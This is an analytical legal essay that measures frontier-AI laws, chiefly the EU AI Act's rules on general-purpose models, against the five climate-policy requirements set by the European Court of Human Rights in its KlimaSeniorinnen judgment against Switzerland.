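# Frontier-AI laws measured against the KlimaSeniorinnen requirements of the European Court of Human Rights

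## The Court's five requirements and how Switzerland failed them

On 9 April 2024, in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. An association of older Swiss women had complained that the country was doing too little against climate change and that this harmed their health. It was the first time the Court had held a state responsible under human rights law for failing to limit climate change. Paragraph 550 of the judgment lists five things the Court will look at when it assesses a state's climate rules: an overall goal, intermediate targets, evidence of compliance, updating, and timely and consistent action.

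The judges wrote this list for greenhouse gases, but its structure is fairly general and suggests a way to examine other laws on large-scale risks. These include the frontier-AI laws of the European Union, South Korea and several American states, which place safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the details of the judgment, above all how much freedom the Court left to states and which of Switzerland's failures it counted.

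### Positive obligations and the margin of appreciation

The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is larger than the European Union and includes Switzerland. The Court hears complaints under the Convention, normally only after the national courts have had the chance to rule on them. Many Convention rights read like prohibitions on the state, which may not, for example, torture people or pry into their family life. Over the decades the Court has added positive obligations, which require the state to act to protect a right, for instance when a private factory is poisoning its neighbours.

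No article of the Convention protects the environment as such. The Court has handled pollution mainly under Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, and also under Article 2, the right to life. From those cases it had drawn a general duty, which it restated in KlimaSeniorinnen. A state must have rules that fit the activity and its level of risk. The rules must cover licensing, operation and supervision, and must require operators to take practical precautions. The authorities must also enforce the rules. How much a state must do in a given case depends partly on where the threat comes from and how far it can be reduced.

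The Court leaves national authorities some room for choice in how they meet this duty, known as the margin of appreciation. In environmental cases this margin has usually been wide. The Court asks whether the authorities showed due diligence and weighed the competing interests, but does not determine exactly what they should have done. A state that failed to use one measure provided for in its own law may still meet its duty through another. Before deciding, officials must investigate enough to predict and evaluate the harm, but they do not need measurable data on every aspect of the problem.

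### Who sued, and over what

Wewerinke-Singh (2025) recounts the history of the case in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*. She is an international lawyer who intervened in the case alongside an environmental organisation, so she is not a neutral observer, but the chronology is uncontroversial. In 2016 more than 1,000 women of pensionable age founded KlimaSeniorinnen (roughly "senior women for the climate"). They argued that heatwaves endanger older women in particular, and that November they petitioned the Swiss government for stricter measures in line with a warming limit of 1.5°C. Four members aged 75 or over joined the association in court. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed their complaint in 2018, and the Federal Supreme Court did so in 2020. Both courts held that climate policy did not affect the women intensely enough for them to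 sue. The women and the association applied to the European Court of Human Rights in November 2020.

The case reached the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation. The Court required individuals to show a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection. It rejected the four individuals' complaints because none of them had shown this, since ordinary precautions against heat were available to them in Switzerland. The association, which by then had more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73, won its case. The Court accepted it as a body genuinely qualified to act for people under threat, without asking whether any member would have qualified alone. The judges found a violation of Article 8 by sixteen votes to one. They also unanimously found a violation of Article 6, because the Swiss courts had never seriously examined the association's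 complaint. They considered it unnecessary to rule on Article 2.

On the same day, the Court dismissed two other climate complaints. In one, six young Portuguese had sued 33 states. As Wewerinke-Singh explains, the Court refused to hold 32 of them responsible to people living outside their territory, and sent the applicants back to the Portuguese courts for their claim against Portugal. A state therefore owes the duty in the Swiss case only to people within its jurisdiction, even though the emissions harm everyone.

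### Paragraph 550

The Court first held that Article 8 entitles individuals to effective state protection from serious harm that climate change causes to their lives, health, well-being and quality of life. From this it derived a "primary duty" to adopt rules capable of limiting that harm and to apply them in practice. Each state must cut its emissions substantially and progressively to reach net neutrality, in principle within three decades. It must also set its targets and timelines in a binding national framework, not just in a speech or strategy paper.

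Before setting out the duty, the Court distinguished two levels of the margin of appreciation, the discretion it leaves to states (§ 543). States have a narrow margin in deciding whether to fight climate change and what aims to set, but a wide one in choosing the means. A government may choose freely between a carbon tax and a subsidy for heat pumps, for example, but it is not free to go without an adequate goal.

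The Court's reasons for giving states little discretion over their climate goals matter to anyone who wants to apply the judgment to another field. The Court cited the scientific evidence of how climate change affects people's rights, the urgency of the matter, the severity of the consequences and the grave risk that they become irreversible. It mentioned that emissions do harm across borders and that states have a poor record of dealing with the danger. It also relied on the states' existing consensus that carbon neutrality was their common goal. Several of these considerations could apply to other large risks, but a similar consensus is harder to find elsewhere.

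Then comes the list. When the Court assesses whether a state has stayed within its margin, it will examine whether the national authorities, legislative, executive or judicial, had "due regard" to the need to do the following:

- (a) Set an overall goal with a date and a quantity. The state adopts general measures that specify "a target timeline for achieving carbon neutrality" and the remaining carbon budget, which is the total greenhouse gas it may still emit before it gets there. "Another equivalent method of quantification" will also do.
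- (b) Set intermediate targets and pathways, by sector or by some other method, that are "deemed capable, in principle" of reaching the overall goal in time.
- (c) Provide evidence showing whether the state has met the targets or is on the way to meeting them.
- (d) Use "the best available evidence" to keep the targets up to date, and do so with due diligence.
- (e) Act "in good time and in an appropriate and consistent manner", both in devising the laws and measures and in carrying them out.

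The phrase "due regard" is softer than "must", and the next paragraph of the judgment softens the test further. The Court will make an overall assessment, so falling short on one of the five requirements alone will not necessarily put a state in breach (§ 551). The requirements are still more than suggestions, because the Court wrote them to give content to an obligation it had just declared binding, and it used them to find a violation in the Swiss case.

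A state also has two sets of duties outside the list. It must supplement its emission cuts with adaptation measures that relieve the most severe or imminent consequences of warming, with attention to people who need particular protection (§ 552). It must also give the public access to information relevant to its decisions and have procedures for taking the views of the people affected into account (§ 554). The Court did not examine Switzerland's adaptation measures, because a failure to limit emissions was enough by itself for a violation.

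### How the Court marked Switzerland

Switzerland's CO2 Act of 2011 required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020. The Court found that this target was too low when the legislature adopted it and that Switzerland then missed it. In August 2009 the Federal Council, which is the Swiss government, had itself reported that industrialised countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40% over the same period to limit warming to 2 to 2.4°C, a looser limit than the 1.5°C that states now aim for. From 2013 to 2020, Swiss emissions averaged only about 11% below the 1990 level.

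Switzerland lacked rules for the period after 2020. In December 2017 the Federal Council proposed halving emissions by 2030, with a 30% cut at home and the rest through measures abroad. Voters rejected the revised act in a referendum in June 2021. The government argued in Strasbourg that voters had rejected the means and not the aim, which may well be true. The Court replied that a gap in the law existed after the vote, regardless of how a country organises its legislative process. In December 2021 Parliament filled the gap only up to 2024, with a reduction of 1.5% a year.

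Switzerland had adopted a longer-term law, the Climate Act of September 2022, which voters confirmed in June 2023. It set a target of net-zero emissions by 2050, a 75% cut by 2040, average cuts for the decades in between, and indicative values for buildings, transport and industry. As written, the act comes close to what requirements (a) and (b) describe. But it had not yet come into force when the judges adopted their judgment on 14 February 2024, and its intermediate targets began only in 2031. Because the older act ran out in 2024, Switzerland had no statutory target for 2025 to 2030, in the decade that climate scientists regard as decisive.

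The Climate Act also did not set out the concrete measures, which the Federal Council was to propose to parliament "in good time". Given the urgency, the Court had "difficulty accepting" that such a promise met a duty to provide effective protection and to apply it in practice. It also did not accept Switzerland's Paris Agreement pledge to cut emissions by at least half by 2030 as a substitute. The Court acknowledged that the new act was expected to bring progress but held that the act did not cure the defects.

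The Court also gave heavy weight to Switzerland's failure to quantify its remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise. Switzerland disputed that an established method for doing so existed. In its conclusion (§ 573), the Court cited this omission along with the other "critical lacunae" and the missed 2020 target. It held that the state had exceeded its margin of appreciation by failing to act in good time and in an appropriate and consistent manner.

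The Court linked the years without regulation to (a) and (b) and the failure to quantify emissions limits to (a), and its conclusion repeats the wording of (e). It made no separate finding under (c) or (d), although it had facts relevant to both. The government's own figures showed that Switzerland had missed its target, and the government's own 2009 report showed that the target lagged behind the science. The judgment is therefore good evidence of what happens to a state that fails on goals, intermediate targets and timing together, but much weaker evidence about a state whose only fault is poor reporting or outdated targets. Paragraph 551 suggests that the Court might well find no violation in such a case.

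It is also unclear how much the narrow margin contributed to the result. The headnote, which the Court's registry prepares and which does not bind the judges, describes the outcome as a breach of the *wide* margin. If that is right, Switzerland was in breach even though it was free to choose its means, because it chose too few of them too late.

### The dissent and the Swiss reaction

Judge Eicke cast the only vote against the finding under Article 8. He did not dispute the science, called for urgent action on climate change, and agreed that the Swiss courts had wrongly denied the women access to a court. In his separate opinion, he objected that the majority had created a right to climate protection and a matching primary duty with no basis in the text of the Convention or in earlier cases. He noted that the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had repeatedly proposed giving the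 Court express jurisdiction over the environment and that the states had never agreed. He wrote that the majority had "tried to run before it could walk". In his view, the Court could properly have found a violation of Article 6 and, at most, a procedural violation of Article 8.

He also attacked paragraph 550 directly. Judging whether a state keeps its targets updated on the best available evidence would require the Court to evaluate difficult science, a task for which he considered it "ill-equipped and ill-suited". He thought a general consensus that climate change is serious could not justify a narrower margin than the Court had allowed in much simpler disputes, such as those over aircraft noise. In practice, he expected the judgment to tie governments up in litigation over their climate measures and give citizens false hope that courts can supply the answer.

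Wewerinke-Singh replies that the majority showed restraint, since it prescribed no specific emissions target for Switzerland and let the state design its own strategy. She also reports other commentators' view that courts have to step in because governments and parliaments have failed to control the danger. Her point about restraint works better against the charge that judges are making climate policy than against the charge that they invented a right, because a court can invent a right without setting an emissions target. The majority also did set a target of sorts, "net neutrality within, in principle, the next three decades".

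The majority largely avoided the test of the Court's scientific competence that worried Eicke. It declined to settle the parties' dispute about studies critical of Swiss policy and based much of its reasoning on what the Swiss authorities had themselves reported or admitted. It did cite the association's estimate of the remaining carbon budget and drew on the reports of the United Nations' climate panel. But it did not face the harder situation, in which a government has set targets on one reading of contested evidence and the applicants prefer another. The Court would face that situation immediately in a field where the science is less settled than it is for climate change.

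In its response of 28 August 2024, the Swiss government reaffirmed its commitment to the Convention system but objected to extending the Convention to climate change and to complaints by associations, according to Bluewin's *Federal Council critical of climate ruling by the European Court*. Swissinfo's *Swiss government criticises ruling of European Court on climate protection* reported that the government also maintained that Switzerland already met the judgment's requirements, because a revised CO2 Act of 15 March 2024 set out measures for the 2030 targets. This argument has some force because the Court never assessed the revision, which Parliament passed a month after the cut-off date for the law the judges would consider and a few weeks before the judgment. The revision came into effect in January 2025 and aims for a 50% cut in emissions by 2030, which partly fills the gap between 2025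 and 2030.

It does not supply a carbon budget, and the applicants objected. On the day of the government's statement, KlimaSeniorinnen Switzerland and Greenpeace Switzerland replied in *Climate judgment* (2024) that the country's targets still did not rest on a national CO2 budget and that the government had offered no scientific evidence for its position. The Swiss section of the International Commission of Jurists, in a statement headed *Switzerland*, also did not share the government's criticism, and recalled that the Swiss parliament had voiced the same criticism. Both sides have a point, because Switzerland has made progress on intermediate targets since the judgment but has mostly defended its existing position on quantification.

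The dispute has continued before the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that supervises how states carry out the Court's judgments. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* records that the Committee asked Switzerland for a further report in 2026 because it had still not done enough to implement the judgment. On 5 October 2026 the association and Greenpeace complained, in Greenpeace Schweiz's *Klima-Urteil* (2026), that Switzerland was still refusing to comply and now also opposed an independent national climate council to monitor its policy.

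### The list since 2024

The Court has not yet applied the five requirements to a second country. In June 2026, Darian Pavli, a judge of the Court, noted in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026) that there had not yet been a second ruling on the merits of a state's climate obligations. None appears to have followed by early October 2026.

The nearest thing to one is a judgment about Norway. Greenpeace and others had challenged Norwegian licences for oil and gas exploration, arguing that the authorities had not properly assessed the effects on the climate. On 28 October 2025 a Chamber, one of the Court's smaller formations, unanimously found no violation of Article 8. The judges also rejected claims about discrimination, climate anxiety, Indigenous rights and access to an effective remedy, according to Heri and Jamali (2025), *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*.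 The case still established that, before authorising such activity, a state must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive environmental impact assessment, in good faith and on the best available science (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Norway*, 2025). Norway had put off part of its assessment to a later stage of the licensing process. The headnote to the European Court of Human Rights' *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025) records no indication that a deferred assessment was inherently insufficient, and people affected could still challenge a project's authorisation. The ruling concerns procedure for particular decisions and does not change the checks in paragraph 550.

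In the Fliegenschnee decision, which Pavli also discusses, a Chamber concluded that the Convention gives no right to particular mitigation measures, such as a ban on the sale of fossil fuels. He reads this as a consequence of states' wide margin on means, under which the Court looks at a state's aggregate progress and lets the state choose its combination of measures. He reads the KlimaSeniorinnen judgment as stricter on goals. Other international courts have mostly described climate duties as duties of due diligence, which concern conduct, but he considers the duty to reach net zero by about mid-century "something closer to an obligation of outcome". He allows that the words "in principle" may give poorer states some extra time. An article by a single judge isn't binding, but it gives a useful indication of how the requirements are understood within the Court.

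Standing has remained narrow. Pavli lists cases against Italy, Germany, Austria and Norway in which the Court refused to hear individual applicants, though the Norwegian case confirmed that associations can sue over climate change. In January 2025, the Court declined to apply its relaxed rule for associations to a case about the dumping of hazardous waste near Naples. Wewerinke-Singh notes that the Court had justified this rule by specific features of climate change. The Court therefore might not treat every grave, diffuse risk in the same way.

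Meanwhile, national courts have begun to use the judgment. On 28 January 2026 the Hague District Court held that the Netherlands had breached Article 8 by failing to protect the inhabitants of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. Mondaq's *Hague District Court Rules The State Of The Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* describes it as the first recorded case in which a Dutch court applied the *KlimaSeniorinnen* framework. The court gave the state eighteen months to write absolute emission targets into national law and disclose how much it may still emit, an order that nearly matches requirement (a). The state announced an appeal in April, and a decision is unlikely before the end of 2027.

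A second Strasbourg ruling may come in a case against Austria. Mex Müllner, who has multiple sclerosis, loses the ability to walk as the temperature rises past 25°C and needs an electric wheelchair above 30°C. He filed his complaint in 2021, and it was still undecided in July 2026, when Swissinfo covered it in *Austríaco com esclerose múltipla processa país por omissão climática*. He argues that Austria lacks a sufficient legal framework to limit warming. The Court has not yet accepted any individual as a victim in a climate case. If it accepts Müllner, it could assess Austria's laws against the five requirements in paragraph 550.

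## What the five requirements would ask of an AI law

The Convention covers only some of the places that have frontier-AI laws or are considering them. The United Kingdom, Switzerland and all 27 member states of the European Union are parties to it. South Korea and the United States are not, so legislators in Seoul, California, New York and Illinois have no duty to follow paragraph 550. Their statutes can still be measured against the five requirements, and a failure might reveal a weakness, but it would not breach the Convention.

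The Convention doesn't bind companies. A person harmed by an AI model cannot sue its developer in the European Court of Human Rights but may be able to complain there that a state failed to regulate the developer, as the Council of Europe explains in *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, part of its handbook on human rights and AI. A European state's duty is largely the same when the developer is American, as many leading ones are, because the state owes that duty to the people within its jurisdiction. It cannot control what the developer does in California, but it can set conditions for offering models on its own market.

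The EU had not joined the Convention as of June 2025, according to *KlimaSeniorinnen requires the EU to set a 2040 target of at least* (Eckes, 2025). A complaint in Strasbourg about the AI Act would therefore have to name a member state. The EU treaties make Convention rights part of the general principles of EU law, but the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg decides what those principles require.

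### The Bosphorus presumption

The member state would probably reply that it was only applying EU law, and the Strasbourg Court often accepts this. Under the Bosphorus presumption, named after a 2005 case about an aircraft that Ireland had impounded under EU sanctions rules, the Court presumes that a state respected the Convention if it only carried out its obligations as a member of an international organisation. The presumption applies if the organisation protects fundamental rights at least as well as the Convention does, both in the content of the rights and in the means of enforcing them, and the Court generally accepts that the EU does.

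The presumption does not cover choices that EU law leaves to the state. It also does not hold if the protection of rights was manifestly inadequate, and it normally applies only if the EU courts had a real opportunity to review the matter.

Eckes argues that states cannot rely on the presumption when someone challenges their climate targets. EU climate laws set minimum standards and expressly allow states to go further, so a state with weak targets has chosen them. The EU courts have also interpreted their rules on standing so narrowly that individuals and associations can hardly ever challenge EU climate policy directly. Some national courts have refused to examine climate policy because EU law governs it, so people could end up with no court to hear their case. The Strasbourg Court has not yet decided the point because its two climate judgments on the merits concerned Switzerland and Norway,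 which are not in the EU.

Only part of this argument applies to the AI Act. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power over the internal market, and under its first recital member states may not restrict AI unless the Act authorises them to. A government that wanted stricter rules for frontier models would therefore probably have less freedom than it has in climate policy, and so a better claim to the presumption. Access to the EU courts is still a problem, because the narrow rule on standing applies to all general EU acts. States also keep their discretion over matters outside the Act, such as military uses of AI. On balance, a member state that faithfully applied the AI Act would be better protected in Strasbourg than one that faithfully applied EU climate law.

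### The case for transfer

Anyone applying the five requirements to AI has to show that the Convention obliges states to regulate the most dangerous AI at all, and that this obligation has roughly the same content as the climate one. The published arguments mostly address whether the obligation exists.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law generally imposes such a duty. Their argument rests on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. They contend that this has become a general principle of international law, that it now extends to existential risks, and that, combined with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They rely on the size of the potential harm and on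 general agreement that the risk is above zero, without claiming that extinction is likely, and they accept that scientists disagree about the probability. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

The weak point in this argument is that it requires only a probability above zero, which a great many things have. Convention law usually requires that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a *real* risk. Druzin and his co-authors also acknowledge that the exact legal contours of the precautionary principle are still in dispute. And they build on the right to life, which the Court found it unnecessary to rule on in KlimaSeniorinnen.

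The Court has since taken a precautionary approach in Cannavacciuolo, the case about waste dumping near Naples. It held in January 2025 that Italy had violated residents' right to life, even though nobody could establish scientifically how the pollution had affected each applicant's health. It ordered Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform, all within two years. This helps anyone arguing for a duty to regulate AI, because the Court imposed planning and monitoring outside the climate field. But the dumping had gone on for decades, and the authorities had long known that it was dangerous in general, even if its effect on particular people was uncertain. With frontier AI, experts disagree about the danger itself.

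The Council of Europe's handbook makes a more cautious case, which does not depend on the risk of human extinction. A state may be responsible if it failed to take reasonably available measures that had a real prospect of reducing harm, so a complainant need not prove that regulation would have prevented the harm. The state must also give the public essential information about dangerous business activities, including risks that have not yet materialised. Governments normally have a wide margin of appreciation in regulating business, but the handbook says this margin "could be significantly limited" for AI systems that present serious risks to human rights.

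The handbook cites *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), in which workers at a ship-repair yard had been exposed to asbestos, to support the idea that the margin of appreciation shrinks as the threat becomes more serious. The precedent is helpful because the Court found against Malta even though there was no internationally agreed numerical goal for asbestos. The Council of Europe notes in another part of the handbook, *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, that the Court interprets the Convention in the light of present-day conditions and has already applied it to facial recognition and the interception of data. The Council expects the Court to apply it to AI as well.

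The handbook does not bind the Court, though, and its examples of failures that states might have to address are biased algorithms and opaque decisions, which are very different from mass casualties. Its use of "could" also leaves open how serious a risk must be and how well a complainant must prove it. The handbook is fairly strong support for a duty to regulate AI, but much weaker support for the view that this duty includes an overall goal with a date and a number.

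### The case against transfer

The strongest objection is that the Court designed the list for climate change. It adopted what it called a tailored approach because its earlier cases had dealt with local pollution, usually from a single source. It took the substance of the climate duty largely from outside the Convention. The 1.5°C limit came from the Paris Agreement and later decisions by its parties, and the science behind the carbon budget came from reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel.

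This is typical of European climate cases. In *Climate Constitutionalisation in Europe* (2025), Eckes examines nineteen general emission-reduction cases against states and finds that judges have repeatedly used international commitments and climate science to work out what human rights require. In *Urgenda*, the case that forced the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% by 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court even relied on a long series of non-binding conference decisions. The European Court of Human Rights' case-law fact sheet, *Climate change*, also refers to the Paris Agreement and to the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on states' climate obligations.

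A judge in an AI case would have much less guidance, because states have agreed on no comparable goal for AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, provides for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights. But Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address existential risk, and a general duty to mitigate does not set a limit on the risk a government may accept.

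Climate change also has a measurable cause. Warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide humanity has emitted, and a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from. The Court could therefore note that Switzerland's targets would give it 0.2073% of the remaining global carbon budget, although it had only 0.1099% of the world's population. Nobody can do this calculation for AI. The computing power used to train a model is measurable, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and much depends on their safeguards and who uses them. It is also unclear how the risks from different models would add up.

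The Court did not apply its relaxed rule on when associations can sue in Cannavacciuolo, and it may well not apply it in AI cases either. Critics whom Wewerinke-Singh cites find it inconsistent to treat climate change differently from pollution, since pollution can also be global and outlast a generation. The same could be said of the effects of an AI catastrophe. Without the rule, individuals would have to show that a catastrophe that has not happened affects them personally, which very few people could do.

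A last objection is that a human rights court may not be the best forum for AI policy. Abel notes in *The European Court of Human Rights and Climate Change* (2025) that the climate rulings raise this question about climate policy, and the doubt is stronger for AI.

### Which parts survive

These objections barely weaken the basic duty to regulate. Long before it decided a climate case, the Court required states to control dangerous private activities, without relying on a global budget or a treaty target. A state can also act in good time, collect evidence on whether its rules work and keep them up to date without a measurable global cause.

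The objections are much more damaging to requirements (a) and (b). The Court could demand numbers from Switzerland because states had already agreed on the purpose of those numbers. If it demanded a quantified risk limit for AI from the United Kingdom, it would have to decide itself what to quantify, and Judge Eicke's complaint about judges making new law would be stronger.

Numerical limits may still have a place in AI law. Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be extremely improbable, which they interpret as less than about one in a billion per flight hour. They didn't need a global budget for plane crashes to set this limit, but they did need decades of accident data and well-tested engineering methods, which AI regulators lack. A legislature could still choose a provisional limit and revise it later, but a court would find it hard to order one.

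The Strasbourg Court would therefore probably recognise some duty to regulate severe AI risks if a suitable applicant brought a case, but it probably would not go through paragraph 550 item by item. No court ruling or published study appears to have applied the list to an AI law. Judging an AI law against it is therefore an argument by analogy, even when the Convention binds the state.

### EU climate law as a precedent for the method

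Scholars have, however, measured EU climate law against the five requirements. Eckes did so while the EU was debating its 2040 emissions target. She reads requirement (a) to mean that a government must set an explicit carbon budget based on a fair share of what the world may still emit. It cannot set its targets first, add up the emissions they allow and call the total a budget. Switzerland defended a similar approach but did not persuade the Court.

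Eckes then took her figures from the EU's scientific advisory board on climate change. In a 2023 report, the board calculated the EU's fair share of global emissions under several interpretations of fairness, and separately examined more than 1,000 scenarios to see how fast the EU could cut its emissions. Even the most ambitious feasible path led to more emissions than the most lenient fair share allowed. The board recommended cuts of 90 to 95% by 2040, along with support for emission cuts outside the EU. Eckes concludes that a target below 90% within the EU would be incompatible with the Convention, and that even 90% would not be enough without action abroad. In March 2026 the EU adopted a 90% target but allowed international credits to count towards part of it, which falls short of her test.

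Wewerinke-Singh acknowledges that the EU has a comprehensive framework with binding targets. But the Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, rates the EU's commitments as insufficient, and she infers from this that EU climate law may fall short of the Convention's minimum. In *Strategic Climate Litigation before National Courts* (2025), Eckes likewise argues that the Convention requires more of member states than EU law does, and that complying with EU law is therefore no defence.

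Some commentators read the judgment less strictly. Reich, in *Human rights as procedural due process in climate mitigation policies*, presents the ruling as one about procedure, and several others hold that the size of a national carbon budget is largely for the state to decide. On this reading, a government has to produce a figure and account for it, but the Court leaves the choice of figure to the government. The judgment gives the stricter view some support, because the Court compared the Swiss targets with an equal share per person, though it did not prescribe a budget.

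The EU studies show that one can assess a law against paragraph 550 and reach a reasoned conclusion without waiting for a court. But they focus on requirements (a) and (b), and they rely on an outside figure for what would be sufficient. No equivalent figure exists for AI. Comparing an AI law with paragraph 550 can therefore show whether the law contains a target and what legal force the target has, but not yet whether the target is strict enough.

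### Translating the list

Each requirement becomes a question about the text of an AI law or the conduct of the authorities responsible for it. The table shows the climate version of each requirement beside the AI version, which is an adaptation and has no authority from the Court.

| Requirement | What it asks of a climate law | Question for an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Overall goal | A date for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget or an equivalent | Does the law limit the large-scale risk from frontier models, with a number or another usable measure, and fix when the limit applies? |
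| (b) Intermediate targets | Targets and pathways capable in principle of reaching the goal | Does it set steps towards that limit, such as safeguards that developers must have in place before a model reaches a given level of capability? |
| (c) Evidence of compliance | Evidence of whether the state has met its targets or is on the way | Does it produce evidence, open to outside checking, of whether developers and the state are keeping to the limit and the steps? |
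| (d) Updating | Targets kept up to date with due diligence and on the best available evidence | Must someone revise the limit and the steps when evidence about capabilities and risks changes? |
| (e) Timely and consistent action | Laws and measures devised and carried out in good time, appropriately and consistently | Did the authorities act before the risk became acute, and are they applying the law without long gaps or reversals? |

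The requirements on dates carry over least directly from climate law to AI law. Climate goals are set decades ahead because no country can stop emitting overnight, but a limit on AI risk could apply from the day the law enters into force. Its later stages might depend on what models can do rather than on fixed dates. It would therefore be unfair to fail an AI law merely because it has no equivalent of a 2050 target, but fair to fail one that sets no limit at all, now or later.

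Outside checking, in the third row, also goes slightly beyond the wording of the judgment. The Court asked for evidence from the authorities, who can measure or estimate a country's emissions themselves. But much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that build them, and a state that simply passed on their claims would show little.

### Four requirements that depend on a target

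Requirements (c) and (d) both refer to targets in the judgment, although reporting and updating are sensible duties under any law. Under (c), the authorities must provide evidence of whether they have complied with "the relevant GHG reduction targets", and the Court cross-refers to (a) and (b). Under (d), they must keep those targets up to date. A state that has set no targets therefore has nothing to report on or update under these requirements.

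Taken literally, this means that an AI law without state-set targets fails four of the five requirements, however much information it collects. It could still meet (e), which concerns how the authorities make and apply their laws and measures. This is a correct reading of the text, but it is rather misleading as a score because it counts one omission four times. Without such targets, a law that forced developers to report every serious incident within days would get the same result as a law that required no reporting. The Court assessed Switzerland's record as a whole and did not count failures.

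For this reason it helps to grade each law on two readings:

- On the strict reading, a law meets a requirement only if the state itself has set the target that the requirement refers to.
- On the functional reading, a substitute that does the same work is enough, such as a developer's own target that the law makes binding.

Suppose a law requires each developer to write a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits severe risks. The framework must state the level of risk at which the company will withhold a model, and the regulator can fine the company for releasing a model above that level. On the strict reading, the law has no overall goal, because the legislature never decided how much risk is acceptable. On the functional reading, the company's limit might serve as that goal, but it should not count if the company could raise it whenever it became inconvenient,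 because it would then constrain very little.

Both readings have some basis in the judgment. Two features support the strict one: the Court addressed the list to national authorities and wanted the targets in a binding national framework. The Court also refused to accept Switzerland's pledge under the Paris Agreement in place of domestic rules. The words "another equivalent method of quantification" in (a) support the functional reading, as does the wide margin that states have in choosing their means. That reading also fits the way states have long controlled dangerous industries, by requiring operators to take precautions. But although the Court was flexible about how a state expresses its goal, it never suggested that a state could leave the goal to the companies it regulates. The strict reading is therefore the better interpretation of (a). The functional reading is easier to defend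 for (b), (c) and (d), where the choice of means matters more.

Three grades are enough for either reading:

- Met: the law contains the whole element in binding form, and it applies to the severe risks of frontier models.
- Partly met: the law contains a recognisable part of the element, for example a goal without any measure, or a reporting duty that covers only some of the relevant risks.
- Not met: the element is missing, or exists only in a voluntary promise or policy paper.

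The grades for (a) to (d) describe what a law requires once it is in force. Late commencement, postponed duties and weak enforcement count under (e), so that a single delay does not lower every grade. A failing grade could support an argument, though not a decisive one, that the United Kingdom is in breach of the Convention. For California, the same grade only identifies something the legislature left out.

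## The laws being measured: whom they cover and who enforces them

The frontier-AI laws of the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois cover developers mainly according to how many arithmetic operations went into training a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and the others' is 10²⁶. Ten thousand chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second, running continuously, would reach the EU's threshold in about twelve days and the higher one in about four months. The count is a crude guide to danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts and so knows early whether the law will apply.

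### The EU's rules on models and its rules on uses

The AI Act is better known for its rules on particular uses of AI. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The next covers "high-risk" uses, including software that sorts CVs or scores exams. These rules depend on what a system is for. Capability alone does not make a model high-risk in this sense, and a CV sorter can be high-risk even if it runs on a small, outdated model.

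Chapter V of the AI Act, on general-purpose models, is the EU's frontier-AI law, and it already applies. The Act's high-risk duties were postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 by the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The two sets of rules are easy to confuse because many people describe the Omnibus simply as a delay of the AI Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls that description incomplete, since much of the Act already applies.

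Chapter V requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. These duties have little to do with catastrophes. The safety duties are in Article 55 and apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate and stress-test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

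Under Article 51, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example because many businesses use it. There is no revenue threshold, and releasing a model as open source does not remove the systemic-risk duties. An American developer is covered if it places its model on the EU market.

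Chapter V has a gap for models that never reach the market. Under Recital 97, the chapter's duties should not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, as long as this use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore keep its most capable model for its own research and argue that the Act does not apply to it. The American state laws do cover internal use.

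The Commission enforces Chapter V through its AI Office, and national authorities have only a supporting role. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Legal 500, the Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office gained inspection powers and can impose periodic penalty payments.

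As an EU regulation, the Act applies directly in all 27 member states, so its legal form is stronger than that of the strategy papers and political pledges the Court found insufficient in the Swiss case. However, the duty to "mitigate" systemic risks is very open-ended, and much of its practical meaning comes from a voluntary code of practice.

### The legal status of the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice in a process run by the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security describes what providers of models with systemic risk can do to satisfy Article 55, starting with a written safety framework. Under the Act, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard replaces it. A provider that does not adhere to the code must show the Commission that it complies by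 other adequate means.

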